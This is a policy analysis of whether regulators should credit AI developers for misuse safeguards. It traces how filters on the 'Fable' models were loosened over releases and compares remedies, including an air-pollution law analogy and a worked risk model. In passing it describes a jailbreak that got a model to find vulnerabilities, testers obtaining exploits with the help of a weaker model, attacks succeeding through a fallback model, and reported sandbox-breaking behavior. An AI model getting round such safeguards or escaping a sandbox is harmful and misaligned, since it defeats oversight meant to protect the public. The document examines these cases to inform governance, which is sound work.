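The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic designed the cyber classifier on the original Fable 5 to block offensive tasks in general, including reconnaissance, discovery and exploit writing. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities. It still passes requests for exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs to Anthropic's Opus models.

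Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and says this is partly because the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities. The reduction therefore reflects both a shorter list of blocked uses and a filter that better recognizes forbidden requests, and Anthropic did not publish how much each contributed.

The bypass that led to the June shutdown consisted largely of getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic offered much the same ability to everyone. It had a reasonable case, since finding flaws is a normal part of defending software and Anthropic had confirmed that less capable models could find the ones in the June report. But a regulator that had given Fable 5 a lighter designation in June because its safeguards blocked this use would have relied on a safeguard that was gone by September.

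Anthropic did not loosen every safeguard. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber filters because the model was more capable than its predecessor. The company also found no critical-severity jailbreak.

A change in data retention attracted less attention. Some business customers wanted Anthropic to keep none of their data, and Anthropic is building a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The classifiers can still block requests, but misuse that develops over several weeks is harder to spot, or to investigate later, without stored records. These customers may well be low-risk, but a credit rule based only on classifiers would not account for the change.

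### Evidence that tells the two apart

The number of blocked requests is a poor guide to whether safeguards have been weakened, as the invented figures below illustrate. Each of the three changes makes the safeguards block 80% fewer harmless requests.

| Version | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 5% | 1% |
| Better classifier | 1% | 1% |
| Same classifier with a looser threshold | 1% | 4% |
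| Shorter list of forbidden uses | 1% | 1% by the new list, more by the old one |

To find out whether an update has weakened a model's safeguards, a tester needs to try the same set of new dangerous requests on the old and new versions, and score both by the list of forbidden uses that applied when the developer received the lighter designation. If the developer has since shortened that list, the regulator can decide separately whether the newly permitted use is acceptable.

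Skilled attackers should also spend similar effort testing both versions. paddo reports that testers at the firm Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests over 74 hours without getting Fable 5.1 to write a working exploit by itself, but obtained four with the help of a second, weaker model. This is good evidence that the ban on exploits works to some extent, but without the same test on Fable 5, it doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 is better or worse protected.

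The tester has to examine the whole product, including the fallback model. In one of Anthropic's tests of attacks on coding agents, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through an answer from the fallback model, and none came through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1 itself. So a stricter filter can make a product less safe in some respects if it sends more traffic to a model that is easier to manipulate.

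Each new version's safeguards should be compared with those of the version that received the lighter designation, because small changes add up. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic's successive figures use different measures, so combining them gives only a rough idea of how much a filter can loosen in five months. On that basis, 100 biology blocks at launch would have fallen to 15 in August and nine in November, and 100 cybersecurity blocks would have fallen to 40 and then 16.

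Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. That may be true, but a developer could honestly make the same claim after every release while protection slowly declined. Suppose safeguards are expected to miss 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, and each of five updates raises that number by a fifth. The first update would raise it to 12, an increase too small for the test to distinguish from chance. After all five, it would be about 25.

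Safeguards that are only as robust as before also give less protection if the model has become more dangerous. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Pogorelec said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. Permission to search for flaws therefore lets users find more of them with each release, even if the rules stay the same.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

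Developers can also weaken safeguards openly by changing the frameworks that require them. By spring 2025, the frameworks of all three leading developers allowed them to do less if their competitors did less.

Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, criticizes a clause of this kind in version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The clause let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

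OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly announce any adjustment to its safeguards, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says more generally that whether the company adopts its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, because some safeguards do little for society unless all developers use them.

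These clauses rely on the marginal-risk argument and share its weakness, which is that small additions of risk accumulate. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of its rival limits the decline but doesn't prevent it. A regulator should therefore base credit for safeguards on what they achieve, regardless of what other developers are doing.

Revisions have also dropped or narrowed some commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks for severe harm, saying it would handle that risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that it also no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned versions of its models, a change OpenAI did not include in its list of revisions. As described earlier, Anthropic narrowed its security commitments in May 2025, and in February 2026 it narrowed its commitment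 to meet its strictest standards unilaterally.

Some revisions strengthen a framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Google's best-known lapse that year was in its conduct rather than its framework. Ayobami notes that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limits, despite a commitment to publish such information. Google said the release was experimental, and it published a card a few weeks later.

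ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that each of the three companies has "walked back or worked around" its commitments over the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. This describes the trend fairly, though some of the changes had defensible reasons. California now requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it harder to revise a framework quietly, but the public may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

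### The EU's duty to notify again

If the European Commission accepts a developer's argument that its model does not belong in the upper class, paragraph 42 of the EU's guidelines requires the developer to notify the Commission again when any of the facts behind the decision change substantially. The developer must also do so if it learns that such a change is coming, or that the original information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then put the model back in the upper class.

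Suppose the Commission excluded the invented model because it did badly on hard tests, and its developer then planned another round of training that would bring it close to the leading models. The developer would have to tell the Commission about the plan without waiting until the model was finished.

The rule would not currently apply if a filter were weakened, because paragraph 40 excludes mitigations from the decision. A lawmaker who wanted to give credit for safeguards could adapt the rule by listing them among the facts that matter. For a classifier, the listed facts might include its miss rate on a fixed kind of test, the uses it blocks, the fallback model and the customers exempt from it.

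The adapted rule would still have three gaps. The guidelines don't define a "substantial" change, so a developer could decide that each small adjustment was not substantial. The Commission "may" reverse its decision but has no deadline for doing so. The rule also depends on the developer reporting its own rollback. The guidelines mention fines for failing to make the original notification, but not specifically for failing to notify again.

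### "Once in, always in"

American air-pollution law has dealt with this problem for more than 30 years. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" of hazardous air pollutants if it emits, or has the potential to emit, at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Major sources must meet stricter standards than smaller emitters, which the law calls "area sources."

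A plant's potential to emit is roughly what it would release if it ran at full capacity all year, but the calculation can take legally binding limits into account. A factory that could emit 40 tons of a solvent might accept a permit that requires it to run a pollution filter and keep its emissions below 10 tons. It would then count as an area source. This lets an active safeguard lower the factory's designation, which chemical and nuclear regulators mostly don't allow. The factory has to keep records so inspectors can check that it stays under the limit, and it breaks the law if it turns the filter off.

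In 1995, the EPA adopted a "once in, always in" policy to prevent backsliding. A plant could avoid being classed as a major source by accepting limits on its emissions, but only until the first date on which it had to comply with a major-source standard. After that, the standard applied permanently. If a plant would emit 100 tons a year without controls, a standard requiring a 98% cut would reduce its emissions to two tons. If the plant could then leave the class by promising to stay below 10 tons, it could legally let its emissions rise almost fivefold. The circularity argument about AI safeguards concerns the same danger, that a developer could weaken a model's safeguards after they had earned it a lighter designation.

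The EPA withdrew the policy in January 2018 because the law's definition of a major source contains no such deadline. Critics had also made the incentive argument for regulatory credit, saying that plants had no reason to cut their emissions below the threshold if they would face the same duties anyway. A 2020 rule confirmed that a plant can become an area source at any time if it accepts suitable limits.

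In September 2024, the EPA restored part of the old policy for seven pollutants, including mercury, that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Plants that emitted them and were subject to certain major-source standards had to keep meeting those standards even if they left the class. Congress overturned this rule in June 2025 under the Congressional Review Act, which also bars the agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. The 2020 rule therefore applies again, and a plant can leave the class at any time.

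The 2024 rule was a sensible compromise, and an AI law could copy its structure. Developers could get credit for filters against ordinary cybercrime at any time, while duties concerning biological weapons would remain regardless of the developer's safeguards. The history also shows the risk of creating credit through guidance alone. The EPA made and withdrew its "once in, always in" policy by memo, and the European Commission could revise paragraphs 40 and 42 without a new law.

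The comparison is imperfect. A permit can cap solvent at a number of tons, which an inspector can measure and which will mean the same thing next year. But a classifier's miss rate depends on who is attacking it and with what tools, so an AI developer could leave every filter unchanged and still provide less protection than before.

### Comparing the remedies

No single remedy catches every kind of rollback.

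| Remedy | What it handles well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a change | Planned changes by an honest developer | Secret or accidental changes |
| Continuous outside testing | Changes that affect the model's answers | Weaker monitoring, and exemptions for particular customers |
| An expiry date | Slow decline and new methods of attack | Anything that happens before the date |
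| Automatic return to full duties | Delay by the regulator | Changes that nobody has detected |
| Penalties | Deliberate concealment | Honest mistakes, and companies that expect not to be caught |

Giving notice takes little effort, but a developer may adjust its classifiers every week, and a regulator could not read a report on each adjustment. The duty to give notice should therefore cover only changes that loosen a safeguard or allow a previously forbidden use. A developer that discovers a jailbreak must be free to tighten its filters at once. The August biology update would have needed notice under this rule, and the developer could have attached test results for the old and new classifiers.

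Outside testing works without the developer's honesty, and its frequency matters more than one might expect. Suppose each test has a chance d of detecting a rollback, and the tests come every N days. If the rollback starts at a random time and the tests are independent, the average delay before detection is

N × (1/d − 1/2).

A thorough annual test that catches 90% of rollbacks would detect one an average of 223 days after it happens. A quick monthly test that catches only half of them would reduce the average to 45 days. Testers can run the quick test through ordinary customer accounts, but those accounts wouldn't reveal a gap like the one in the filters on Anthropic's contractors. To find such a gap, the regulator needs access to the developer's records of its filter settings.

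An expiry date on a lighter designation puts the burden of proof back on the developer. If the designation lasts a year, the developer must then show again that its safeguards work against current attacks, and the full duties return if it doesn't reapply. This also helps when the filters have stayed the same but attackers have improved. If the period is very short, repeated applications would cost developers more than the lighter designation saved them.

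Making the return to full duties automatic would fix the weak "may" in paragraph 42. The trigger should be something the developer controls, such as switching off a classifier that counted toward the lighter designation or missing a deadline for repairing one. An outsider's report of a jailbreak should not trigger it on its own, since that would discourage outside testing. Some duties, such as incident reporting, can resume the same day, but a developer that has skipped a round of evaluations may need weeks to catch up.

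Penalties are most useful for making the other remedies credible. A developer that reports a loosened filter should lose only the credit, while one that hides it should pay a fine that grows with each day of concealment. Otherwise, a company that had already hidden the change for a month would have little reason to report it.

Notice and outside testing are the most valuable remedies, because an honest developer will report most plans to weaken safeguards in advance and the tests put pressure on a dishonest one. The other remedies mainly limit the damage when both fail. None of them can affect weights that a developer has already published.

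## Drafting a credit rule, with a worked example

A workable rule would keep every highly capable model in the upper class and let developers with proven safeguards do somewhat less work on customer misuse. It should not go further, because customer misuse is only one way a model can cause harm. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much risk would remain even with a perfect filter.

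### The procedure

A legislator could write the rule in eight steps:

1. Designate the model by training compute at first, and later by tests of what it can do with its safeguards off.
2. List the duties that come with the designation.
3. Match each duty to the route to harm that it addresses.
4. Decide which duties a given safeguard could lighten.
5. Require the developer to prove how well the safeguard works.
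6. Discount the result, because tests miss weaknesses and attackers improve.
7. Cap the relief, however good the result.
8. Set an expiry date and the events that end the credit early.

For safeguards against customer misuse, steps 2 to 4 might produce this table:

| Duty | Route to harm | Could the safeguards lighten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the safeguards and monitor accounts | Public misuse | No, because the credit depends on them |
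| Have outsiders test the safeguards | Public misuse | Yes, by making the tests less frequent |
| Protect the weights | Theft | No |
| Assess and report internal use | Internal use | Only if the safeguards also run inside the company |
| Contain the model during training and testing | Training | No |
| Test full capabilities and report incidents | All of them | No |

Matching duties to routes can also reveal gaps in a law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. If that is right, EU law may contain no firm duty to put in the fifth row.

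The relief in the second row resembles the EU Code of Practice's exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, that exception also spares developers from publishing summaries.

### What the developer has to prove

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn jailbreak tests into an estimate of risk. Skilled testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes. A separate team measures how long an account ban delays an attacker, and the developer adds that to the total. The developer then estimates how many amateur attackers would spend that long and how many would succeed. Finally, it subtracts the harm these attackers would have done without the model.

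Testing continues after release. If the results suggest that the risk will exceed a set limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to reach the limit, so one month was enough time to respond.

This works only if attacks are slow. Clymer and colleagues mostly assume that attackers need the model's help over days or weeks, and they leave faster attacks as an open question, so their method suits biological weapons better than cyberattacks. It covers only amateurs with less than $30,000, so it cannot justify credit for stopping experts. They call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question when a safety case, a structured argument like theirs,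 can justify releasing a model.

EU regulators should already receive some of the evidence they would need. Under the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must compare the model's risk with mitigations in place to its risk when its capabilities are fully brought out. They must also list the foreseeable conditions under which their case for going ahead would no longer hold. A regulator could end the credit when any of those conditions occurs.

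Someone at the company should also be accountable for the figures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how a "risk owner" in safety-critical industries decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The rule could require a named executive in that role to sign the credit application.

### How much risk remains

Suppose the developer of the invented model, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, offers it through a public API without any misuse safeguards. Call the harm it would cause in an average year 100 units. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model:

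- 60 units come from public misuse
- 15 come from stolen weights
- 15 come from internal use
- 10 come from training and testing

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often someone starts an attack by the chance that it succeeds and by the harm it does if it succeeds. The 60 units could come from the 200 attackers a year in the earlier example, if 1% succeeded and each success did 30 units of harm.

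A misuse safeguard reduces only the first item, so

remaining risk = 100 − (units from public misuse × fraction stopped).

If the safeguard stops 90% of public misuse, 100 − 60 × 0.9 = 46 units of risk remain. If it stops 50%, 70 remain. A perfect safeguard still leaves 40. A developer could truthfully advertise that its filter stops 90% of public misuse, even though the filter removes only 54% of the total risk.

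The answer changes a lot if public misuse makes up a different share of the 100 units:

| Units from public misuse | Left if the safeguard stops 50% | Left if it stops 90% | Left if it stops everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85 | 73 | 70 |
| 60 | 70 | 46 | 40 |
| 80 | 60 | 28 | 20 |

If only 30 units come from public misuse, a perfect safeguard leaves as much risk as a mediocre one does when public misuse accounts for 60. The safeguard may also change the other items. If strong filters made theft more attractive and doubled its contribution to 30 units, the 90% safeguard would leave 61 units instead of 46.

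Murray and colleagues give each input as a range for this kind of reason. If a regulator thought public misuse might account for anything from 30 to 80 units, it could say only that the 90% safeguard leaves between 28 and 73 units.

Developers seeking credit would have a reason to claim that public misuse causes nearly all the harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may encourage artificially low estimates, and recommend using such limits to inform decisions but not determine them. The regulator should therefore base the credit on the fraction of misuse that a safeguard stops, which the regulator can at least test, and use the total as a rough check.

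### The discount, the cap and the cost of credit

Suppose tests suggest that the safeguard stops 90% of misuse, with a plausible range of 80% to 95%. The regulator takes the low end and cuts it by a quarter, because attackers will improve before the next test. It treats the safeguard as stopping 60% of misuse, which leaves 64 units. The Code already tells developers to include a safety margin in case someone bypasses or deactivates a mitigation, but doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

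The discount could also depend on the type of safeguard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* ranks mitigations by the level at which they act: training data first, then the model, the system around it and the wider world. By that ranking, filtered training data might deserve a smaller discount than a classifier, but the test result should still matter more than the type of safeguard.

Suppose the full duties include 12 outside tests of the misuse safeguards each year. A 60% credit would reduce that number to about five, but capping the credit at one half keeps it at six.

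With this relief, the regulator will take longer to discover a rollback. If each test has an even chance of catching one, the average delay rises from about 46 days to about 91. A rollback that removed the safeguard completely would add harm at a rate of 54 units a year, so the extra eighth of a year would add about seven units. If the chance of such a rollback is 10% a year, the relief adds about 0.7 units of harm a year on average.

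The possible benefit is much larger. If the credit persuades a developer to install the 90% safeguard instead of the 50% one, the remaining risk falls by 24 units. The credit is worth giving if it has more than about a 3% chance of changing the developer's decision. If the chance of a rollback were 50%, that threshold would rise to about 14%.

The credit could last six months, to match the Code's reporting schedule. It should end early if the developer switches off a safeguard the credit is based on or misses the one-month deadline for a repair.

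### If the developer publishes the weights

Once the developer publishes the weights, the 54 units that the safeguard removed come back, and the total returns to at least 100. It could go much higher, because the 15 units for stolen weights reflect a low chance of theft. Suppose they came from a 10% chance each year of a theft that would do 150 units of harm. After publication, anyone who would have stolen the weights can download them, so those 15 units become 150 and the total becomes 60 + 150 + 15 + 10 = 235.

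Under the Code, the duty to secure a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them, since there is nothing left to protect. The developer therefore has fewer duties once publication has raised the risk. This is another reason for the credit to lapse as soon as the developer gives notice of publication.

### The three options compared

| | Open weights | Public API | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
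| No credit | Upper class, full duties | Upper class, full duties | Upper class, full duties |
| Credit against duties | Upper class, full duties | Upper class, with up to half as many outside misuse tests | The same relief, if the developer proves that its vetting and monitoring work |
| Credit against designation | Upper class, full duties | Could leave the class | Could leave the class |

If vetting and monitoring stopped 95% of misuse, the vetted release would leave 43 units, only three fewer than the public API with a 90% safeguard. Restricting access further gains little once the filters are good, because it doesn't affect the other 40 units.

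Without credit, the regulator has fewer claims to judge, and developers with weak safeguards benefit because their more careful rivals get no advantage. ARI's plan comes close to giving no credit. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, so the invented model alone would not bring its developer under the plan. The required level of protection could never fall, and a developer that demonstrated a stronger measure could prompt the government to raise the standard for everyone. That would benefit the public, but it might also discourage a developer from disclosing a promising safeguard. The regulator would still have to test capabilities and check that safeguards met the standard. Giving no credit fails gradually, as developers settle for the required minimum.

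With credit against duties, developers with strong safeguards save some money, and the public benefits if more companies build such safeguards. Open-weight developers and companies that cannot afford to prove their safeguards work are at a disadvantage to their rivals. The regulator needs testers who can adapt their attacks to the model's defenses, and access to the developer's filter settings. If it overrates a safeguard, it will learn of the mistake later than under the full duties, but it will still get incident reports and the results of six tests a year.

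Credit against designation saves developers the most, but it requires a limit on the total remaining risk. If the limit were 50 units, the 90% safeguard would pass at face value, with 46 units of risk remaining, but fail after the discount, with 64. If the limit were below 40, no misuse safeguard could pass. The regulator would therefore also have to estimate the risks from theft, internal use and training, which it can see very little of from outside the company.

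Once a model left the class, its developer would also no longer have the duties that keep those other risks down. If those risks then grew by half, from 40 units to 60, the total would be 66, almost as high as the 70 units left by the much weaker safeguard under full duties. The public would bear this extra risk, and without incident reports the regulator might never find out.

### The case for having no credit rule

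The best argument against any credit is that regulators have too few staff to check the evidence. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan. Other counts are slightly higher. Pisonero Hernández (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*) quotes the Commission as saying that the AI safety unit had more than 40, and Uuk puts it at about 40 in the fall. Fortune (2026) reported that another 38 people would join the AI Office. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit, even though they assumed only 5 to 15 developers would have the heavier duties.

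Hiring is difficult too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, while the AI Office had €46.5 million, and that at least two AI Office staff had moved to the institute. The AI Office also has little enforcement experience. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026.

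Suppose two people need three months to review each application, and the credit lasts six months, so each developer applies twice a year. Reviewing applications from 15 developers would then take 15 person-years a year, more than a third of a 40-person unit's time. The unit would have 90 fewer outside tests to follow up, which at ten working days each would save only about four person-years. On these assumptions, the credit would take far more of the regulator's time than it saved, although some supporters hope it would reduce the workload.

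The evidence may also be out of date by the time the review ends. A three-month review of Claude Fable 5, begun at its release on June 9, would have ended just after Fable 5.1 replaced it. A compute trigger, by contrast, requires little more than a notification form and some arithmetic.

These are strong reasons to give little credit for now, but weaker reasons never to have a credit rule. The regulator has to judge safeguards anyway, because developers in the upper class must reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If it cannot tell whether a filter deserves credit, it will also struggle to tell whether the developer has met that duty. Refusing credit does not solve this problem, though it makes a mistake less harmful.

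A law can also put the burden of the regulator's limited capacity on applicants. The full duties would continue until the regulator approved the credit, the developer would pay for the review, and the regulator could turn down an application it had no time to assess. ARI would let private verifiers take over work only in areas where the regulator certifies that enough of them are available. A credit rule could similarly take effect for one type of risk at a time, once the regulator had shown that it could run the necessary tests.

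Developers whose models have fallen behind the leaders have a stronger claim to relief, and their claim is easier to check. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to update the compute threshold and create a "rapid and reliable" way to contest a designation. Either change could leave the unit with fewer models to supervise and more time to examine the safeguards on the most dangerous ones.
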